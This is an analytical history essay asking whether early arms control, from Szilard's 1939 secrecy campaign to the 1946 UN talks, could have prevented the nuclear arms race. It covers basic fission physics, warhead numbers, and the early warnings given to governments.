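# Whether early arms control could have prevented the nuclear arms race

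## Fission, the arms race and the claim to be tested

In the nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union each built up their nuclear arsenals in response to the other. It began with the two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945. Forty years later the two countries held tens of thousands of warheads between them. Some physicists had foreseen the race before any bomb existed, and some of them tried to stop it, first by asking colleagues to keep their results secret and later by lobbying presidents and prime ministers. After the war, governments argued at the United Nations over how to prevent an arms race, but none of these efforts worked.

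Whether they could have worked is a counterfactual question about arms control, meaning a question about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. Arms control is any agreed limit on making, holding, testing or using a weapon, from a bare promise to inspection and joint ownership. Answering the question takes some physics, because the physics determined what an agreement would have had to limit and how easily a government could have cheated.

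### Fission and the chain reaction

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus by a neutron, one of the uncharged particles inside nuclei. The split releases a great deal of energy for so small an object, but Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts a useful release of energy at more than 10^20 times that of a single fission.

A chain reaction closes that gap. A splitting nucleus releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. One fission then leads to k^n fissions in the nth round. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is exactly 1, it continues at a steady rate. If k is above 1, it grows exponentially. With k = 2, the number of fissions per round passes 10^20 after 67 rounds, which take about a millionth of a second in a bomb.

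Only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb. The two that matter here are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. The two forms are chemically identical, so separating them takes enormous plants that exploit the tiny difference in weight. Plutonium-239 forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it by ordinary, though dangerously radioactive, chemical processing.

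A reactor and a bomb use the same reaction in different ways. Reactor operators hold k at 1. They surround the uranium with a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, which slows the neutrons. Slow neutrons are more likely to cause fission, so a well-designed reactor can run on natural uranium. A bomb needs concentrated fissile material, and reactor fuel is too dilute to explode like one. A bomb also needs fast neutrons, because with slow neutrons the heat would push the material apart before much of it had reacted, and the bomb would fizzle.

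A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for weapons. Nuclear power is therefore a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A government that built it for civilian purposes inevitably acquired some of the means to make weapons.

### From Hahn's laboratory to the first Soviet test

All five major powers in the Second World War worked on an atomic bomb, but only the United States finished one before the war ended.

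| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | The chemist Otto Hahn discovers fission in Germany. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch work out the basic theory within weeks. |
| April 1939 | German officials hold a secret meeting on fission, and the war office starts a project. The Soviet Union also opens an official programme during the year. |
| October 1939 | President Franklin Roosevelt receives a letter from Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, and the United States sets up a Uranium Committee. |
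| 1940 | The British government puts serious support behind its own programme. |
| 1941 | Japan builds up a team of about 100 researchers. After the German invasion, the Soviet Union moves its nuclear work far down its list of priorities. |
| September 1942 | Leslie Groves, an army engineer, takes charge of the American project, which gets top priority for supplies. |
| 1943 | The Soviet Union returns to the problem with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. |
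| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first bomb in New Mexico. |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |
| January 1946 | The United Nations sets up an Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) to propose international control. |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb. |

The American lead looks less secure in the detailed history than in a table. For three years a badly run committee oversaw the programme, which spent about $15 million in all. British scientists had meanwhile pulled ahead on theory and sent over their findings in the MAUD report. According to Ord, the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British side, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and the physicists he briefed then pressed the case in Washington. *International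 Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates the resulting Manhattan Project from October 1941, while Ord counts from September 1942, when the serious spending began. Britain, short of resources, later paused its own work and joined the American project as junior partner.

Mistakes as well as shortages slowed the other programmes. German scientists mismeasured graphite, ruled it out as a moderator and had to rely on scarce heavy water. They came close to a self-sustaining reactor only in early 1945, weeks before Allied troops arrived. Soviet physicists wrongly concluded that any reactor would need enriched uranium, and they corrected the error only after spies reported in 1943 what the Americans and British were doing.

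By Ord's reckoning, the United States took six and a half years and spent $1.83 billion to get from the discovery of fission to a working weapon. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of GDP, and the total came to about 0.75 per cent of one year's GDP. The project employed some 125,000 people at the height of construction and, because turnover was high, around half a million overall. It was a very large industrial project, but its total cost equalled about nine days of American war spending, so a great power that wanted a bomb could afford one.

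Scientific work took about 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee took 60 per cent and the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State another 20. A bomb programme in the 1940s therefore needed vast factories, which inspectors might hope to find. This advantage would not last, because soon after the war small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got the gas centrifuge working, which separated uranium about fifty times more efficiently than the wartime methods. By the end of the war the Americans and British also controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but low-grade ore is too common for any such control to be permanent.

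### The size of the race

At the end of 1945 the United States had two bombs. Vaynman and Williams (2005) put its arsenal at 200 weapons by 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. The buildup after that was much larger.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union (Russia from 1991) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1965 | 31,149 | 6,129 |
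| 1985 | 21,392 | 39,197 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

The American figures come largely from declassified records. According to NNSA, the government agency that maintains the country's warheads, the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967. Soviet figures are outside estimates, which range from about 39,000 to 45,000 warheads for the mid-1980s. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the worldwide peak at roughly 70,300 warheads in 1986.

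In 1950 the United States and the Soviet Union together had 304 weapons, less than half of one per cent of the later world peak, so nearly all of the build-up came after the first Soviet test. The two countries also did not build at the same pace. During the 1950s the United States added more than 18,000 warheads, while the Soviet Union added 1,600. The Soviet Union then kept building through the 1970s and early 1980s while the American total fell. The race as a whole can fairly be described as each side building in answer to the other, but that does not explain every increase, and an agreement that removed one side's fear of the other might have left some of the growth in place.

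The world total is now far lower. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and waiting to be dismantled. The total is still falling slowly as the United States and Russia dismantle old warheads, but the usable stockpile grew by about 130 in a year. China, with some 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal.

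No treaty now caps the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, the 2010 agreement that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep respecting its central limits, Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and no negotiations have followed. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" without setting a date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

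### Four things "prevented" can mean

People who say that early action could have prevented the arms race may have quite different outcomes in mind, and evidence against one may not count against another.

The most ambitious version of the claim is that early arms control could have produced a world without the bomb. Every state able to build one would have had to refrain indefinitely, yet five governments pursued the bomb within three years of Hahn's discovery of fission.

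A second possibility is that one or more states acquire nuclear weapons, or learn how to make them, but no competitive build-up follows. In 1946 the American government proposed international ownership of atomic plants, which aimed at something like this. States would still have known how to make the bomb, but none would have held an arsenal.

Another possibility is a smaller arms race. Britain and France each stopped at a few hundred weapons, so owning the bomb does not by itself commit a country to building tens of thousands. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that the world has built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 per cent of them in the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia). Britain's stockpile peaked at around 500. No treaty held Britain to that number, and it had the protection of an American alliance,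 so the comparison does not prove that Washington and Moscow could have stopped there.

The last of the four outcomes is a later arms race. This is the easiest to achieve, but its value is the hardest to judge. An arsenal that starts growing in 1955 instead of 1949 may still reach the same size, so a delay could have mattered very little. It could also have mattered a good deal if it had carried the two powers past Stalin's death in 1953, or given them time to settle the disputes in Europe that damaged their relations.

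One reason to distinguish these outcomes is that limits on how many countries had the bomb did little to limit how many bombs the United States and the Soviet Union built. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, points out in Asterisk that only nine countries have the bomb today, although many more could have built it. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. That forecast failed, largely because most governments weighed the drawbacks and decided against building the bomb. Over the same decades, the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing, and they still held some 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended.

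### The argument in four premises

Put as strongly as possible, the claim that early action would have prevented the race runs like this:

1. The danger was foreseen in time.
2. Those able to build the bomb could have been brought to agree on limits.
3. Breaches of the agreement could have been detected, or would not have paid.
4. The agreement would have outlasted war and political rupture.

Therefore early action would have prevented the nuclear arms race.

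The first premise requires that somebody saw the danger, and that somebody with the power to act believed in it strongly enough to give something up. These were rarely the same people. Even inside the bomb programmes, many scientists doubted at first that anyone could separate enough uranium-235, because the industrial effort looked impossible. A warning about a weapon that might never work gave governments little reason to restrict themselves.

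Under the second premise, who had to agree depends on the date. In early 1939, persuading a few dozen physicists in half a dozen countries might have been enough. By 1940, governments at war with one another would have had to agree. After Japan's surrender, an agreement depended mainly on the United States and the Soviet Union, with Britain in a smaller role, but the two main powers trusted each other less and less.

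The third premise concerns verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. The dual-use problem makes this hard because finding a reactor does not prove a breach. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may also expose the other to spying or attack, a problem political scientists call the transparency-security trade-off. Under the premise, an agreement can survive weak inspection if cheating gains the cheater little, but that is difficult to arrange with nuclear weapons. A few hidden bombs matter little against a rival with thousands but a great deal against a rival with none, so the closer an agreement came to abolishing the bomb, the more a successful cheat stood to gain.

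The fourth premise concerns what happens after the signing. A promise made in the spring of 1939 would have been tested by a world war within months, and one made in 1945 by the Berlin blockade and the Korean War within five years.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 24 per cent. A person can therefore find every step of the argument fairly plausible and still think the conclusion probably false.

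Refuting one premise defeats this argument, but it does not show that the race was inevitable. Even without an agreement, the United States might have built fewer weapons for reasons of cost or doctrine. Less ambitious outcomes also require weaker premises. An agreement that collapsed after five years would fail the fourth premise if the aim was a world without the bomb, but it might still have delayed the race.

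### How to judge what would have happened

Historians cannot rerun 1939, but those who take counterfactuals seriously follow rules that keep them from writing fiction. The first is to change as little as possible. If the Soviet Union had been a liberal democracy, there might well have been no nuclear arms race, but that supposition changes so much that we can learn nothing about arms control from it. Oliphant's flight is a better candidate. If he had stayed in Britain, or if the MAUD report had reached the American scientists when it arrived, the date of the first bomb might have moved by months or more, and nothing else about the world of 1941 would need to change.

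American leaders in 1945 did not know that their nuclear monopoly would last only four years. As late as 1949, according to Asterisk, American intelligence analysts thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb within months of the forecast being made. Leaders who expect a long lead have less reason to bargain it away, so a fair counterfactual has to keep that expectation in place unless the proposed change would itself have corrected it.

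A different choice might also have made no difference. Historians call an outcome overdetermined when it had several causes, each sufficient alone, so that removing one would change nothing. The discovery of the chain reaction after Hahn's announcement looks like a clear case. In January 1939 Szilard wanted to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the two physicists he thought most likely to think of a chain reaction, to keep quiet about it, but a bad cold kept him in bed. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all reached the idea independently within about a week. Szilard could not have prevented that even if he had been well, though it remains an open question whether he could have persuaded them to say nothing.

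Zaidi and Dafoe apply the same word, "overdetermined", to the failure of the 1946 negotiations. They argue that the Americans and Soviets expected very different things from a deal, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. If that is right, a better-drafted American plan would have failed too. But their judgement covers only the 1946 talks and does not extend to 1944, when the two countries were still fighting Germany together, let alone to 1939.

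A single case also supports only limited conclusions. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early nuclear years as close to a single observation, in which one large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the result. They conclude that it is more useful to study the details of the process, such as how officials took in new information and what they came to believe about the other side, than to rely mainly on the final outcome. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. That gap matters most for the second premise, because half of the question is what Stalin would have accepted.

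### Five decision windows

A decision window is a period in which particular people could still have taken a particular early action. Five such windows cover the serious possibilities.

The first period runs from 1933 to 1938. Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, saw its military use and kept it secret. Lev Landau had the same idea independently in the Soviet Union a year later. Neither knew of a material that would make it work. From 1934 several laboratories were splitting uranium without realising it. No one in these years could yet describe the weapon that arms control would have had to limit.

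The second window, 1939 to 1941, runs from the news of fission to the United States' commitment to build a bomb. Physicists could still have withheld their results. Governments could, in principle, have exchanged a peaceful-use promise, a commitment to use nuclear technology only for civilian purposes such as electricity. The bomb was still a theory and no state had spent much on it, but Europe was sliding into war.

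In 1942 and 1943 the American project was growing fast, driven by fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and hardly anyone with authority was thinking about limits. The next chance to set them came in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his worries about a post-war arms race to Winston Churchill in May and to Roosevelt in August. From then until the New Mexico test in July 1945, the two leaders and Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, could have told their Soviet ally about the bomb before using it.

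The fourth window, from the bombing of Hiroshima through 1946, was the only one in which governments formally negotiated. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), and the following June the United States and the Soviet Union each presented a plan to it. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control, and by the end of the year the talks had failed.

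The last window ran from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the first American test of a hydrogen device in 1952. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. By 1949 it was too late to prevent the atomic bomb, and a race of some kind had started. But the arsenals were still in the hundreds, and the United States had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which neither side yet had.

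## Were the warnings early and firm enough to act on?

Scientists and novelists wrote about atomic weapons decades before anyone could build one, so the first premise, that people foresaw the danger, is true in a weak sense. But a government can do little with a prediction alone. A warning is usable if it comes early enough to act on, if people in power find it credible, and if it is specific about what they should do. For arms control, the recommended action must also be some kind of restraint, and even the best warnings of 1939 to 1941 fell short on this point.

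### Speculation before fission

Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had studied radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford, wrote in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", perhaps lacking only a detonator. H. G. Wells based his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) on the idea, and in it atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. During the First World War, Soddy concluded that people would have to learn to live without war. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), by Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, traces many such predictions, several by Nobel laureates. Practical proposals were much rarer. In 1927 the Bishop of Ripon suggested, half in jest, that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years, and most scientists thought the idea hopeless.

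In September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine". He had good reason for doubt. Physicists at his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. With protons of one million electronvolts, an experimenter put in about six million times as much energy as came out.

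Rutherford's remark prompted Szilard, who had just fled Germany, to look for a way around this problem. Nuclei repel protons but not neutrons, so an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction without an accelerator. Szilard began applying for patents in the spring of 1934 and assigned the one on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret.

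In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian told Katja Grace that Szilard hoped a secret military patent would attract official interest and money. It attracted neither, and Wellerstein thinks the sceptics had a point. The patent depended on a nuclear process that nobody had observed. Szilard did not have fission in mind, and the elements he favoured, first beryllium and later indium, do not work. In the last days of 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. A month later, after hearing of Hahn's discovery of fission, he cabled London to ignore the letter.

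Arms control would not have been any closer if the Admiralty had been more receptive to Szilard. He wanted to bombard one element after another with neutrons until he found one that could sustain a chain reaction. If he had succeeded, Britain would have discovered fission a few years early, and the bomb would probably have come earlier too.

### A public danger that looked remote

Once physicists had announced fission, anyone who read the newspapers could learn that a uranium bomb was conceivable. *Science News Letter*, an American magazine for lay readers, linked fission to explosives on 11 February 1939. In late April the American Physical Society debated the possibility in front of reporters, and Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could wreck everything for miles around a laboratory. But two weeks earlier he had told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough uranium-235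 would take "the entire efforts of a country". According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists generally expected that if anyone ever made such a weapon, the next generation would do it.

The British and German governments took the warnings seriously enough to compete for uranium, but neither proposed talks with the other. On 22 April Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published a measurement suggesting that each fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Within four days a British minister had asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. By the end of the month German officials had decided to gather their country's stocks and ban exports.

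Officials also had little confidence that a bomb could be built. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought it impossible. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who usually disagreed with Tizard, shared this view and persuaded his friend Churchill to write to the air minister saying much the same. The United States Navy offered $1,500 for research, mainly because it wanted an engine that would let submarines stay underwater.

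C. P. Snow, a scientist and novelist who edited the British magazine *Discovery*, was one of the few who thought through the prospect of an atomic bomb in print. On the eve of the war he wrote that people could not be trusted with such a powerful weapon. But he also argued that every large laboratory would get the same results, so America had to build the bomb before Germany did. Over the next two years, better-informed people repeatedly expressed the same fear and also advised building the bomb first.

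### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 Leo Szilard wanted about 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium for a chain-reaction experiment, at a cost of around $35,000. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, both the Army and the Navy refused to pay. On 16 July he and his fellow physicist Eugene Wigner drove to Einstein's summer house on Long Island. They first meant to ask Einstein to warn Belgium against selling Congolese uranium to Germany, but the plan became a letter to the president, which Szilard helped draft.

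In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) asked for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. His request was small. He suggested that the president appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists and help them find private money, but he did not ask the government to pay for the research.

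The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October, and a new Uranium Committee met ten days later. Government funding came up almost in passing at that meeting, and the military provided $6,000 early in 1940.

The letter came early, and Einstein's name and Sachs's access to the White House made it credible. It led to a research programme on roughly the scale Einstein had suggested. But Wellerstein told Grace that the date of the bomb would hardly have changed without the letter. The Navy was already looking into fission, and he suspects that some other part of the government would have set up a similar committee. Badash and colleagues also think a bomb project was likely without the letter. Persuading Szilard to stay silent in the summer of 1939 would therefore not have prevented much.

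### Why the experts disagreed

In 1939, Einstein could not give Roosevelt a figure for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. The cost of a bomb depended on this mass and on the cost of separating each kilogram, and physicists did not yet know either figure.

In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie in Paris, published an estimate that the critical mass of uranium was 44 tons, or 13 tons with a reflector, a surrounding shell that sends escaping neutrons back. No aircraft could have carried either. Perrin was working with uranium in general, though Ord describes his figures as being for uranium-235. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Otto Frisch asked early in 1940 what would happen with uranium-235 alone. He and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, then did the calculation.

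Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, calculated the critical radius of a ball of uranium-235 from the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. This distance is 1/(nσ), where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the effective target area of one nucleus. They assumed a cross-section of 10^-23 square centimetres, which gave a distance of 2.6 centimetres and a critical radius of 0.8 times that, or 2.1 centimetres. A ball of that size would weigh about 600 grams, a little over a pound.

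The cross-section they assumed was about eight times the best modern value, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021). In their formula the radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, and the mass grows with the cube of the radius, so this error alone would have made their estimate of the critical mass more than 500 times too small. They had also ignored scattering, in which neutrons bounce off nuclei and take longer to escape, and that error partly cancelled the first. The true critical mass is 46 kilograms, about 75 times their estimate.

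British physicists soon suspected that 600 grams was too low. The MAUD Committee (1941), which the British government had set up to study the idea, used better measurements. The US National Academy of Sciences (1941) gave a range so wide that it covered nearly every serious estimate.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Perrin | 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons with a reflector |
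| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg of uranium-235 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | 9 kg, or 43 kg on pessimistic assumptions |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg |
| April 1943 | Physicists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory | 60 kg |
| Modern value | | 46 kg |

Nobody could directly measure how much uranium a bomb would need until someone had separated a usable sample of uranium-235. Estimates ranged from a pound to dozens of tons, so a sceptic such as Tizard could reasonably expect in 1939 that the true figure was near the high end.

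The cost estimates were worse, and all were too low. The MAUD Committee expected a plant that could separate a kilogram of uranium-235 a day to cost £5 million, or $20 million, and thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Ord calculates that the American uranium-235 plants cost more than 40 times as much. The plants are roughly comparable, since by the end of the war the American ones also produced about a kilogram a day, enough for one 64-kilogram bomb every two months. The National Academy of Sciences expected the separation plant to cost between $50 million and $100 million. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, estimated that the whole project would cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final cost.

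Only an accurate estimate of the bomb's cost might have held the American government back in 1941, and nobody was able to make one. Badash and colleagues remark that history might have been different if anyone had foreseen that it would be two billion dollars. After Pearl Harbor, though, the United States might have paid anyway.

### Why precise warnings led governments to build

Frisch and Peierls also wrote a plain-language version for officials. They explained that no structure could withstand such a bomb and no shelter would protect people on a large scale. They did not know whether German scientists had had the same idea, but they thought it quite possible. They argued that the best reply to a German bomb would be a British one, so Britain should start production as soon as possible, "even if it is not intended to use the bomb". They doubted that Britain would want to use it, because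 it would kill so many civilians.

The calculation that a pound of uranium-235 could destroy a city centre gave officials reason to believe in the danger, but also to think that Britain could probably afford to make a bomb itself. Restraint would have required the German government's cooperation in the middle of a war, and some way to check on it. Frisch and Peierls thought checking would be difficult because a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice. The plants that were eventually built were enormous, but nobody knew in 1940 that they would be.

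The members of the MAUD Committee wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but they concluded that a bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive. They argued that the work would not be wasted even if the war ended first, except "in the unlikely event of complete disarmament", because no nation would risk being without such a weapon. They were already using the logic of an arms race as a reason to go ahead four years before Hiroshima.

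Their report changed minds in Washington. James Conant, the president of Harvard, who helped oversee war research, had wanted to shelve the uranium project until the war was over. When physicists showed him definite plans in September 1941, he replied that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first" (quoted in Nuclear Museum, 2014). The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes the report's influence to its specific plans and its authors' high standing in the United States. Bush had the National Academy of Sciences check the British conclusions, and its committee advised "urgent development". None of these people suggested approaching another government about limits.

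### Without the fear of a German bomb

If fear of Germany drove the American programme, there might have been no bomb without that fear. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Walker finds it difficult to imagine the United States spending so much on so futuristic a weapon without the German uranium project and credible reports of it. He finds it equally difficult to imagine a comparable Soviet effort without the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Japan. If he is right, there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945, and no arms race immediately afterwards, without the German project.

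The first step explains the motive convincingly, but it is less convincing about what would have removed it. Frisch and Peierls feared a German bomb without any evidence that Germany was building one, and Ord is surprised by how little the Americans and British then did to spy on the German programme. Germany's enemies might well have feared a uranium project even if German scientists had never started one. Removing the fear would have taken a bigger change to history, either no war with Germany or reliable news by about 1942 that the German effort was small. Later news might have made little difference, since the Americans still tested their bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May.

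There is good evidence for the second step. The Soviet government expanded its small programme after spies reported on Western work, and expanded it again immediately after Hiroshima. Ord compares a bomb programme to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything. A government that stopped short would have spent its money for nothing, and none could know in advance how much would be enough. Hiroshima proved that a bomb could be built. Without that proof, Soviet leaders would have had to risk the money on an uncertain result in a country devastated by war.

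Peacetime research would probably still have led to a bomb. The French physicists were working towards a reactor for industrial power, and the United States Navy wanted one for submarines. All five wartime powers began work on reactors before they knew that a reactor would also make material for a bomb. Once reactors were running, someone would have noticed the plutonium. The work would have gone more slowly, because few peacetime governments would have paid for a plant the size of Oak Ridge based only on a theory. A reasonable guess is that the first bomb would have come in the 1950s.

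If the bomb had come later, it would have been easier to control in some ways. No country would have had a monopoly to protect or an arsenal to give up, and governments could have agreed on rules for reactors before anyone had tested a weapon. Inspection, however, would have been harder. Several countries might already have had civilian reactors, and a country that cheated could have used centrifuges to enrich uranium in a much smaller plant than Oak Ridge. The public also would not have seen what the bomb did to a city. In January 1944 Szilard told Bush that unless atomic weapons were used in the war, the public would not understand their power and would not accept the sacrifices peace required.

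Walker's counterfactual is a good argument that the arms race would have started later. It gives little reason to expect a smaller one, since the American and Soviet quarrel over Europe did not depend on the bomb. It also involves no arms control, which would have required an agreement that relieved the fear of Germany and that Hitler's government kept.

### How far the first premise holds

For 1933 to 1938 the premise fails, because officials had no good reason to believe Szilard.

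Between 1939 and 1941, the warnings were early and firm enough to act on only in part, because they became credible after the best opportunity for restraint had passed. Restraint would have required the least sacrifice in the spring and summer of 1939, when officials thought the bomb too unlikely to give anything up for. British officials had a credible warning by the spring of 1940 and American officials by the autumn of 1941. Both warnings came after Britain had gone to war with Germany, and the scientists who gave them advised building the bomb.

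In 1942 and 1943 the leaders took the bomb seriously but heard little about what would follow it. Roosevelt had reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and Ord recounts that Bush told the scientists not to discuss it. In 1944 Bohr approached Churchill and Roosevelt with a proposal for avoiding an arms race. Bush pressed the Secretary of War to plan for international control, and the Franck Report, which Szilard co-wrote, argued for it in June 1945. From 1944 on, the warnings were early and firm enough to act on, because they came before anyone had used the bomb, they were specific about restraint, and some of them reached people with power.

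Hiroshima had shown that the weapon worked. In September 1945 Bush wrote to Truman that the choice was between "a secret arms race on atomic energy" and international collaboration. By 1949 American leaders also knew that a hydrogen bomb might be feasible. They therefore had a usable warning in both of the last two windows, and the chances of preventing the race depended on the other three premises.

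## Agreements among physicists to keep fission secret or leave the bomb unbuilt

In 1939 most officials doubted that anyone could build an atomic bomb, so physicists had the subject largely to themselves. They could have kept their results secret, to stop some governments from learning how to make a bomb, or refused to build one for any government. Leo Szilard tried to organise secrecy in the spring of 1939 and nearly got the agreement he wanted. Nobody organised a refusal, but Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German uranium project, reportedly said after the war that twelve people could have prevented the bomb by agreeing among themselves.

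### Szilard's plan

Szilard had wanted a secrecy agreement since 1935, when he suggested to Lindemann at Oxford that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien and suspected Szilard of wanting to profit from his patents.

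In January 1939 Szilard asked Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, to keep work on fission secret. Szilard recalled in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* that their colleague Isidor Rabi passed on the request and came back with Fermi's answer, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi thought it was cautious to play down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it was cautious to prepare for it.

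On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back papers and that he would cable if they decided to, but he did not ask Joliot-Curie to hold back his own. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie on behalf of a refugee scientist. He mentioned that he was working on fission but did not bring up secrecy. The French group could reasonably conclude that Fermi would publish first if they waited. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

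The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons on 3 March, and they and Fermi's group sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong, but he agreed to accept the majority's view. When they heard about the French paper, Fermi argued that they had nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the average number of neutrons per fission, which determined whether a chain reaction was possible. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

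While Pegram thought it over, Szilard's friends approached other laboratories. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee, cabled a plan to his old friend Halban and to Patrick Blackett in Manchester. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile they would send the manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

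Blackett and John Cockcroft, another leading British physicist, agreed to support the plan. A group in Washington that had also seen neutrons from uranium promised to hold back its future papers. Bohr doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. By early April the French were the main group yet to agree.

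### Why Joliot-Curie refused

On 5 April the French group replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington results. Szilard answered that the Washington group had seen only delayed neutrons, which fission fragments give off some seconds later, and that this discovery was harmless. Joliot-Curie replied that he had studied the question and wanted to publish. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* a paper estimating between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper, which alarmed several governments, made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The Columbia group's own estimate of two had made one look barely possible.

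Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too, partly because of a misunderstanding, by Szilard's account. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia experiments, and took this as proof that the secret was out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet.

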